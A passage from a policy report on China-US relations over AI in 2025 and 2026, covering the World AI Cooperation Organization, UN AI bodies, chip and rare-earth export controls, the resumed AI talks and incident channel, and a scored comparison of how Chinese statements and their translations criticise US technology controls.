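Other speakers were more interested in extreme risks. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States and China should discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, replicate itself or learn automatically (Cao, 2025, *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*). In the same week, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, held a meeting in Shanghai. Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others there asked governments to make developers demonstrate the safety of advanced models, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. They made these specific requests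 in a year when the official channel between China and the United States was inactive.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's main announcement was a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, later shortened to WAICO. Cao reports that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu described it as a platform for practical cooperation and a response to developing countries that wanted to close the gap in AI. China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. According to w.media, Ma presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany.

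On 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed an intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as independent and says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping announced its creation on 17 July and called it an answer to the Global South.

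The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. Neither account lists any G7 or European Union country, including Germany, which had sent people to Ma's roundtable. South Korea, which had also sent people, is not listed either. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

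Signing the agreement shows that a government intends to join, but many countries then need their parliament's approval. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms that China was the first country to do so. By then the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so it is too early to judge it by its work.

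The published descriptions of WAICO do not give it power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or investigate an accident. They also leave its relation to the UN vague. When a reporter asked about this, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that China was committed to governing AI within the UN framework and that WAICO would help to align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). He did not explain why this required a separate organisation. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, which suggests that he did not regard it as a rival, though he may have chosen not to say so.

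### The UN panel and dialogue

In the eleventh point of the Shanghai plan, China asked countries to support two UN bodies that governments had agreed in principle, in September 2024, to create. The General Assembly set them up without a vote on 26 August 2025, a month after the plan.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No country may have more than two experts on the panel. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a summary each year. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and it excluded military AI from the panel's work. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss such findings, and like the panel, it cannot issue rules.

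China supported both, and Ma Zhaoxu went to New York in September for the high-level meeting that launched the dialogue. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control over AI.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue has any control to centralise, so the objection does not describe them accurately. It makes more sense as a warning about what they might lead to. In February 2026 the United States went further and voted against the list of panel members, which included two Chinese and two American experts. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2.

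Trump supported at least one international project on AI risk, though he chose the danger and wanted the United States to lead. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system.

China risked little by backing the UN bodies, since they cannot restrict Chinese developers. But China does not control the panel, whose reports may describe dangers in Chinese models as well as American ones. China's support is therefore slightly better evidence of interest in AI safety than anything it said at its own conference.

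### The subsidiaries rule and the rare-earth controls

BIS resumed tightening the controls in September, when it added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. On 29 September it extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they own 50% or more. The restrictions had not previously covered these subsidiaries.

BIS adds together the stakes held by different listed companies. Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a chip designer in Shenzhen and another owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so an American supplier now needs a licence to sell to the designer. The supplier must work out who owns its customer, which is often hard in China. A listed company could still free a subsidiary from the restrictions by selling it outright, as Huawei had done with Honor.

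The rule had been expected. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS was reportedly preparing it in July. But the timing angered the Chinese government, because the two governments had held trade talks in Madrid two weeks earlier and Trump and Xi had spoken by phone on 19 September.

China answered on 9 October with its most far-reaching export controls so far. It added five rare earths to the seven it had restricted in April. It also announced that from 1 December, companies abroad would need a Chinese licence to ship certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. A magnet made in Japan and sold to a factory in Germany could therefore require permission from Beijing. The American foreign direct product rules work in much the same way. Chinese officials would review case by case any licence applications linked to the most advanced chips or to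 AI research with potential military uses.

China now also had an export control that referred to AI. It applied to materials, and China justified it on military grounds, as the United States had justified its first rule of 2022.

On 10 October, Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and restrict exports of critical software. Neither side let the dispute spread to AI forums. China's third capacity-building workshop went ahead on 20 October, less than two weeks before the tariff was due to take effect, though cancelling the workshop would have put no pressure on Washington.

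### The truce at Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November and to halve a 20% tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year and to buy American soybeans. Exports of the seven rare earths that China had restricted in April still needed licences, and the American limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force.

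AI safety barely featured in the talks between Trump and Xi. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as an area with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal migration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet on the agreement covered trade, fentanyl and minerals, but not the risks of AI. The presidents announced no AI talks and did not publicly repeat the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that they had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell models.

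Biden and Xi had put AI risk on the agenda at their last two meetings. At Busan, chips had become something to bargain over and safety had almost disappeared from the discussion. Xi's mention of AI suggests that China was still open to discussing safety, but a single word in a list is weak evidence that it was pushing hard for those talks.

### Leadership or a contest for influence

China's proposals in 2025 were arguably more substantial than those of any earlier year. In 2024 it had produced a UN resolution, a declaration, an action plan and the Group of Friends. In 2025 it added a new action plan, a safety association and, for the first time, a permanent organisation with a treaty and a headquarters. China and the United States held no official meetings on AI safety that year.

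Chinese officials present this as leadership, with some justification, since few other governments were offering developing countries training and infrastructure on this scale. According to Cao, Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, praised China's role when she visited Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a commentary sympathetic to Beijing, contrasts an open and inclusive Chinese path with an American one built around export controls. That contrast is too simple, because China imposed its own export controls on rare earths in October, but the United States made it more plausible by refusing to sign the AI summit statement in Paris and rejecting global AI governance at the UN in New York.

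The other view is that China was competing for influence. Caixin Global sees WAICO as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. If a ministry in Ethiopia adopts technical standards that members worked out in Shanghai, Chinese systems are likely to fit them from the start, and switching to an American supplier later becomes expensive. Lutnick hoped to hold on to Chinese developers in much the same way. In July 2026 Xi also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. The centres should bring more officials into contact with Chinese products.

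China could want both influence and stronger global governance. Support for something it did not run, or that might disadvantage it, would suggest a wish to strengthen global governance, and China did support the UN panel. But WAICO is based in China and outside the UN, although China has insisted for years that the UN should be the main channel. Influence better explains that choice. A government mainly worried about dangerous AI would also probably have given its new organisation some role in testing or accident reporting, and nothing published about WAICO mentions one.

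It is harder to say whether the chip controls pushed China into these forums. The H20 decision came only twelve days before the action plan was published, too late to have shaped it, and the subsidiaries rule came after both the plan and the WAICO proposal. The earlier controls may have made Beijing more eager for partners who could not restrict it. But Washington's retreat from international AI governance would have given China an opening even without the chip controls.

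Progress on WAICO also did not track changes in US chip controls. China announced the organization when Washington was easing the controls and kept preparing it when Washington tightened them again. On 1 November, two days after the truce and after Trump had flown home, Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders at their summit in Gyeongju. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) begins its account of the preparations with that meeting.

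## December 2025 to November 2026: eased chip sales, new curbs and resumed talks

In the year after the Busan truce, Washington loosened the chip controls, held its first official talks on AI with Beijing since the Geneva meeting of May 2024, and then tightened the controls again. If China's willingness to talk depended on the controls, talks should have followed the easing and stopped after the tightening.

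### The H200 decision and its small results

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, provided the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200's processing score is 15,824, the same as the H100's and more than six times that of the H20, the best chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China that summer.

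BIS turned the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, and its memory transfers 4,800 gigabytes a second. The seller had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, send China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The buyer had to screen its own customers and keep the chips away from military users. A 25% tariff, announced the next day, let the US government collect its share when the chips entered the United States for testing.

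Chinese companies bought few of the chips the United States had cleared for sale, mainly because of their own government. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society called the earlier openings "effectively dead on arrival" because Beijing had slowed purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. China's leading AI companies wanted the computing power, but its security officials were suspicious. Another contributor, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS, wrote in May that Washington had approved sales to Chinese AI companies and that Beijing was holding up the deal. Six months later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

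Beijing had treated the H20 in much the same way. China left most of the better chips unbought, so it is hard to argue that it was withholding AI talks until it got them. It may still have welcomed the decision as a sign that Washington was backing off.

### Mythos and the change of mind in Washington

More than three months passed between the January rule and the first public sign of talks. China does not seem to have caused the delay. In January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for the official dialogue to resume, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich the next month. Neither spoke for the Chinese government, but the US government showed even less interest. Geopolitechs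 describes official US engagement as largely frozen until 24 April, when the Treasury confirmed that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had changed the situation by then. It appeared to be very good at finding weaknesses in software and quickly turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers, a handful of partners and vetted security specialists, partly because most of the weaknesses had not yet been fixed. Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure to reassess their defences.

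Geopolitechs argues that Mythos gave Washington reasons to want China involved. If American developers had to put models like it through reviews before release, Chinese competitors that faced no reviews would catch up. If the United States restricted access to these models and China did not, a terrorist group or criminal network could get the same capabilities from a Chinese developer. Both arguments depend on China being close behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had reportedly put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the best American models.

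This is one newsletter's interpretation, but Bessent's words support it. In a CNBC interview during the summit, transcribed by Geopolitechs, he described a "step function jump" in ability with Mythos and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He then said the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking, with the aim of keeping such models from non-state actors. He also stressed that China was substantially behind, so a sense of strength may have made the administration more comfortable with talks. He didn't mention the H200.

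Mythos also came to worry Beijing. According to Lee, Chinese officials at first treated the model's abilities as hype or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to fear that American companies would keep such systems to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed to them. Lee thought the model had "at least partly" driven the momentum before the summit, which seems about right. The alarm explains the timing and stated purpose of the talks much better than the chip decision does.

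Even if the H200 decision did not start the talks, it may have helped indirectly. It was part of the wider thaw that began at Busan, without which there might have been no presidential visit and so no opportunity for an agreement. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington is tightening limits on computing power. The easing could have made that objection less pressing.

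### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to launch talks on AI between their governments. The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, although its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit is dated 17 May.

Trump was noncommittal about guardrails. Asked on Fox News whether there would be any, he said "that could be", but added that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". He ended the answer by saying that he did want some. Bessent was keener. According to AI Safety China, he counted the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks.

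In July 2026 Trump confirmed that he and Xi would discuss AI again in Washington in September. Asia Times (2026) quotes a Chinese columnist, Chen Xia, who expected "toothless" clauses on risk and no change to export controls. He thought Trump wanted calm until the November midterm elections, and that US containment of China would become more obvious afterwards.

### AI joins the trade talks

The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, in a room lent by the bank JPMorgan at its headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent had told Axios beforehand that he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected to cover both models that anyone can download and models that companies keep private.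 That week, China's foreign ministry had called for open and inclusive AI development, warned against "fear-mongering" and pushed back on American companies' calls to slow down.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said the discussions excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools. Biden's officials had set the same condition before the 2024 Geneva talks, but China raised the controls there anyway. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported only that the teams had discussed AI and that the exchanges were candid, in-depth and constructive. Unlike in 2024, China did not make its objection to the controls the public message of the meeting, though He may still have raised them in the talks.

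The Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The foreign ministry had led the Chinese team in Geneva. Under the new arrangement, the officials who negotiated over tariffs and rare earths also handled AI risk, and the Chinese side now included the commerce ministry, which usually protests the chip rules. That made it easier for either government to use the AI talks as leverage in the trade dispute.

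### A channel for AI incidents

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The next day both governments announced plans to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) added that the AI dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that its next round would be in November.

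Such a channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent malfunctioned and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington that the agent was out of control would give Chinese engineers time to disconnect the affected machines and give their government a reason to wait. Chinese scholars had aired the idea at home before the United States formally proposed it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that malfunctioning AI could look like a deliberate attack, and proposed communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. In the same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested exchanging incident reports.

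EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing accident is too minor to report. The channel also does nothing to prevent accidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

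CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Chinese state media continued to call it artificial intelligence.

Still, China accepted the AI channel while Washington was refusing to discuss chips. This is the best evidence from 2026 that China did not make safety talks conditional on relief from the controls. But China got other things from the visit, including a two-month extension of the trade truce and further work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side, and it may have regarded the AI channel as part of that exchange.

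### The remote-access rule of 16 November

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips over the internet from data centres abroad, because the diffusion rule meant to curb the practice never took effect. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a new rule aimed at such rentals.

Under the main test, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries, including those under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. An H200 scores 15,824 points, so the limit is about 758 chips. That is enough to run a sizeable AI service but only about a thousandth of the largest known data centre at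 the end of 2025.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, though the seller must report the sale. BIS left the H200 decision in place, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. The rule therefore closed the route through the five countries but still allowed licensed H200 purchases,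 which China was hardly making.

The timing owed much to American politics. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the rule to the scandal over the relationship between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman whom US security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress, which the Democrats had just won. Chen's forecast of a harder line after the elections came true within two weeks, though he probably could not have foreseen the scandal.

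In its press release, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of saying that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury was also leading the AI dialogue. Six days before the rule came out, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Because the Treasury now had a role in both chip controls and the AI talks, suspending the talks would have made more sense than before as a way for China to punish the officials responsible for the rule.

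### Protest in Beijing, a meeting in Shenzhen

China protested the next day. Guo called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Most of this was familiar, but he also accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, an obvious reference to the five added to the licensing list. He said the US had acted against the two sides' "common understandings" as well. He may have meant the pledge that neither government would take steps the other considered a major escalation, which Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, dates to Busan. He did not threaten the AI dialogue in the remarks Xinhua reported.

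Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit that China was hosting. The chip rule took effect the same day. The meeting lasted an hour, and both leaders were conspicuously friendly, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader.

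In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention chips. At their Lima meeting two years earlier, Xi had agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons but also attacked the chip controls. In Shenzhen he publicly warned only about Taiwan, and asked only that the two sides address each other's economic concerns.

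Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment is broader. Letting a drone pick its own target would break it, but might not break the second, because a single strike may not amount to a major action.

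Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments published that statement in the same words, whereas the Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention military decisions. Its line on human control is broad enough to include them, and it repeats what Xi proposed for all AI in 2023. China's official readout from Lima was also incomplete on AI, so the omission does not mean Bessent invented the agreement, but nobody can hold Beijing to his wording. For now, the military commitment is better treated as an American description of the conversation than as an agreed text.

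### The missing November round

Neither government appears to have reported that the round of AI talks promised for November took place. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, and called the matter a work in progress, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still described the November talks as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have treated an hour of talks between the presidents as a substitute for a separate session. Alternatively, their officials may have met without publicity.

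It is unclear whether the chip rule disrupted the talks. If China quietly dropped a round after 16 November, that would be the clearest case so far of the controls damaging them. But Rubio was already sounding vague six days before the rule, and the first exchange had started more than two months later than Bessent predicted, with no new chip rule on this scale to explain the delay. Beijing also announced no suspension, whereas it had announced one for the arms control talks in 2024.

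### How far the controls explain the talks

The order of events in the first half of 2026 fits the idea that easing the chip controls brings talks, but little other evidence supports it. China had wanted to talk before Mythos appeared, and it left most of the H200s unbought. It was the United States that changed its position, and it had no need to be rewarded for easing its own controls. At most, the easing helped create the conditions for a summit, along with the tariff truce and the pause in China's rare-earth controls.

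November is a fairer test of whether tighter controls end talks, because the rule was serious and China objected to it at once. Xi still met Trump three days later and asked for more coordination on AI safety. This is only weak evidence against an automatic link between tighter controls and withdrawal, because Xi had good reasons to keep talking regardless of the rule. He was hosting a summit of leaders from across the region, and cancelling a meeting with his most important guest would have spoiled an event meant to present China as the steadier power. He could also expect to see Trump again in Miami in December, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

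Three days is also a short time to judge China's reaction. China had promised countermeasures without naming them, and the foreign data centres had until February to apply for licences, so neither government yet knew how much computing power Chinese companies would lose. If China wanted to retaliate through the AI talks, it could easily do so by never agreeing on a date for the next round, and outsiders would struggle to tell that apart from the ordinary delays of the previous six months.

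## Complaints of containment in Chinese AI statements, 2022–2025

Xi Jinping criticised the American chip controls when he met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, but the Chinese readout of his meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 does not mention them. The difference could come from a change in American policy, the purpose of the meeting or the change of president. If the controls were turning Beijing against cooperation on AI, China should have complained more often in its AI statements, or named the United States more readily, as the rules tightened between 2022 and 2025.

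### A scale from 0 to 3

A simple scale makes the statements comparable:

- 0: no complaint
- 1: a general appeal for openness or equal rights
- 2: criticism of unnamed states for blocs, monopolies or coercive measures
- 3: the United States named

The scale and scores are this report's own, and another reader might score some texts a point higher or lower. Each text gets the score of its strongest passage. A warning about what unnamed states might do counts as criticism. The score depends on who or what is named, not on how angry the text is, so a polite objection to an American rule scores 3 and a furious attack on "certain countries" scores 2.

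| Date | Text | Wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Ethics paper | "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction" | 2 |
| July 2023 | Security Council statement | "Certain developed countries, in seeking technological hegemony" | 2 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | 2 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley speech | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | 1 |
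| May 2024 | Geneva readout | "U.S. restrictions and repression on China" | 3 |
| July 2024 | UN resolution | "non-discriminatory business environment" | 1 |
| September 2024 | Capacity-building action plan | "principles of fairness and nondiscrimination" | 0 |
| September 2024 | Wang Yi's speech at the UN | "a tool for maintaining hegemony" | 2 |
| November 2024 | Lima readout | "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail" | 3 |
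| February 2025 | Paris speech | | Not scored |
| July 2025 | Shanghai action plan | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | 1 |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai | "exclusive game" | 2 |

Seven of the 11 scored texts criticise other countries, and only two name the United States. The scores do not rise over time. The first three texts all score 2, the 2024 texts range from 0 to 3, and the last two score 1 and 2.

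Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing's speech in Paris is not scored because Xinhua's headline is not enough to rule out a complaint about containment. The headline was that China was willing to promote AI development with other countries.

### How the texts assign blame

In its November 2022 ethics paper, reproduced in AGORA, China asked governments to oppose "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The complaint takes up half a sentence in a paper mostly about ethics rules, data quality and privacy. It scores 2 because it implies that someone is doing the obstructing, though China does not say who.

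China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the Initiative's complaint at the end of a paragraph about equality, in two sentences against exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures. The paragraph starts with every country's right to develop AI and goes on to open-source sharing. At Bletchley two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui followed this paragraph closely. Reuters quotes him on mutual respect, equal rights and open-source release, in the same order. Neither Reuters nor Xinhua reports that he made the complaint. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023) put the speech in the context of the new limits on Nvidia's A800 and H800, so its reporter had good reason to quote such a line, but the article has none. Wu probably left out the complaint, which would suggest that someone in Beijing had chosen a milder text for the occasion.

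Ten days later, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, restored half of it in a summary of the Initiative for The Times. *We will work with global community on AI* (Zheng, 2023) opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI but omits the Initiative's references to monopolies and coercive measures. The article would score 2.

China's complaints about "barriers" became milder over two years. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused certain countries of trying to "artificially create technological barriers". Three months later, in the Initiative, China opposed "creating barriers" through monopolies and coercive measures, without mentioning any particular group of countries. In July 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked everyone to "reduce and remove technology barriers", without saying who had created them. The first two passages score 2 and the last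 scores 1.

The UN resolution of July 2024 also gets a 1. Besides adopting the clause on the business environment, the General Assembly declared that countries "should enjoy equal opportunities" in AI, but added that they should respect intellectual property. It called on governments to "lift obstacles" and gave wider access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills as examples of how to do so, but did not mention export licences. The preamble's line about actions inconsistent with international law comes closest to a 2, but it does not attribute those actions to any state, even an unnamed one.

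In September 2024 the foreign ministry released its capacity-building plan alongside a speech by the foreign minister, Wang Yi. The closest the plan comes to a complaint, in the full text reproduced by Geopolitechs, is a reference to fairness and non-discrimination. The reference introduces a passage on assessing AI risks and has no obvious connection with access to technology, so the plan scores 0. In his speech, Wang warned that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony". The word "maintaining" implies a country that already has hegemony, so the remark scores 2.

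Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This is the weakest of the statements scored 2. He also complained of a chip shortage but did not blame anyone for it.

The Lima readout scores 3 because Xi complained about the containment of China directly to the American president. The sentence containing the complaint does not include the words "United States", but the foreign ministry spokesperson's overview, published a few hours later, makes the target explicit by referring to American "suppression". Xi's opening remarks that day would score only 2. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024), he told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was not what "a major country should pursue". He did not name the country, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) identified the remark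 as "a direct reference to the export control policy".

### The borderline case

Zhang Jun's July 2023 statement is the hardest to score. In the English record of the UN Security Council, he accuses "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony. Another English text of the speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), has "a certain developed country". If he meant only one country, it was almost certainly the United States, because he also accused it of building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct others' technology.

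Both translations are defensible. Zhang's words in the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), are 个别发达国家. Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural, and 个别 (gèbié) can mean "one or a few", so the English translator has to choose. The plural was also reasonable because Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly agreed to join the American limits on chipmaking tools.

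Both English versions also obscure a reference to US policy. In Chinese, Zhang opposed 小院高墙 ("small yard, high walls"), which Chinese listeners would have recognised as the Chinese form of the Biden administration's name for its own technology controls. The English versions render this as "exclusive clubs", which reads only as a general objection to cliques.

The statement still scores 2, because Zhang did not name the United States in any version. Scoring by obvious meaning would turn nearly every 2 into a 3, since the United States is usually the target when Chinese officials complain about blocked technology. The scores would then no longer reflect the officials' choice not to name it.

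### The recurring terms

| Chinese | Literal sense | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| 遏制 (èzhì) | Hold back, keep in check | Containment |
| 打压 (dǎyā) | Strike and press down | Suppression |
| 科技霸权 (kējì bàquán) | Domination in science and technology | Technological hegemony |
| 小院高墙 (xiǎoyuàn gāoqiáng) | Small yard, high walls | Small yard, high fence |
| 脱钩断链 (tuōgōu duànliàn) | Unhook and break the chain | Decoupling and cutting supply chains |

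"Containment" is the broadest accusation. The word also refers to the US Cold War policy of limiting Soviet power, so it implies that Washington wants to hold back China as a whole, not just keep certain chips from its military. "Suppression" is more concrete, and officials can apply it to a single refused licence or Entity List addition.

"Hegemony" here means using a lead to dominate others. The complaint is about how the United States uses the best chips, not that it has them. Beijing also accused both superpowers of hegemony during the Cold War.

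China's foreign ministry uses the same vocabulary in its AI statements as in its protests against the chip rules, but the AI statements often don't name the United States. In October 2022, the day after the first rule, the ministry's spokeswoman accused the United States of preserving its "sci-tech hegemony". In July 2023, Zhang made the same accusation at the Security Council against "certain" countries.

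### What changes in translation

The official English version of the Initiative is milder than the Chinese. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China opposes exclusive groups that "maliciously" (恶意, èyì) obstruct other countries' AI and coercive measures that "maliciously" cut the supply chain. The ministry left the word out of the English both times.

In July 2023, Zhang accused countries of acting to "maliciously obstruct" others. The October text uses the same phrase in Chinese, 恶意阻挠, but its English version is milder, so China appears to have softened its tone if only the English texts are compared. The internet regulator's official repeated the accusation in November, complaining to foreign reporters of a "malicious blockade".

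Translators sometimes sharpen a text slightly. In the foreign ministry's English version of Wang's 2024 speech, AI must not become a tool for "seeking unfair advantages". Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "pursuing advantages". Most countries pursue advantages in technology, so the word "unfair" makes the accusation clearer.

Safety proposals can also differ between English versions. In the UN's English record, Zhang wanted people to be able to press the "pause button" on AI at critical moments. The other English text has "stop button", which matches what he said in Chinese. These are different powers, because operators who pause a system expect to restart it.

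The clearest example is the objection China made at the Geneva talks in May 2024. In Chinese it is a single sentence, in which China makes clear its 严正立场 on American 限制打压 of China in AI. Four English versions appeared within days:

| Version | China's attitude | American conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitechs | "stern stance" | "restrictions and pressure" |
| Keaten and Chan | "stern stance" | "restrictions and pressure" |
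| Global Times | "firm stance" | "restrictions and suppression" |
| CGTN | "solemn position" | "restrictions and repression" |

The adjective 严正 (yánzhèng) combines "strict" with "upright" and has no exact English equivalent. Chinese diplomats use it in set phrases, including the one for lodging a formal protest. "Solemn position" best conveys that ceremonial use. "Stern stance" sounds more like a reprimand, and "firm stance" sounds more like a refusal to give way.

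The translations of 打压 differ even more. "Pressure" could describe ordinary bargaining, while English speakers mostly use "repression" for what a government does to its own people. CGTN's version, which the Chinese government posted on its website, has the most formal adjective and the harshest noun.

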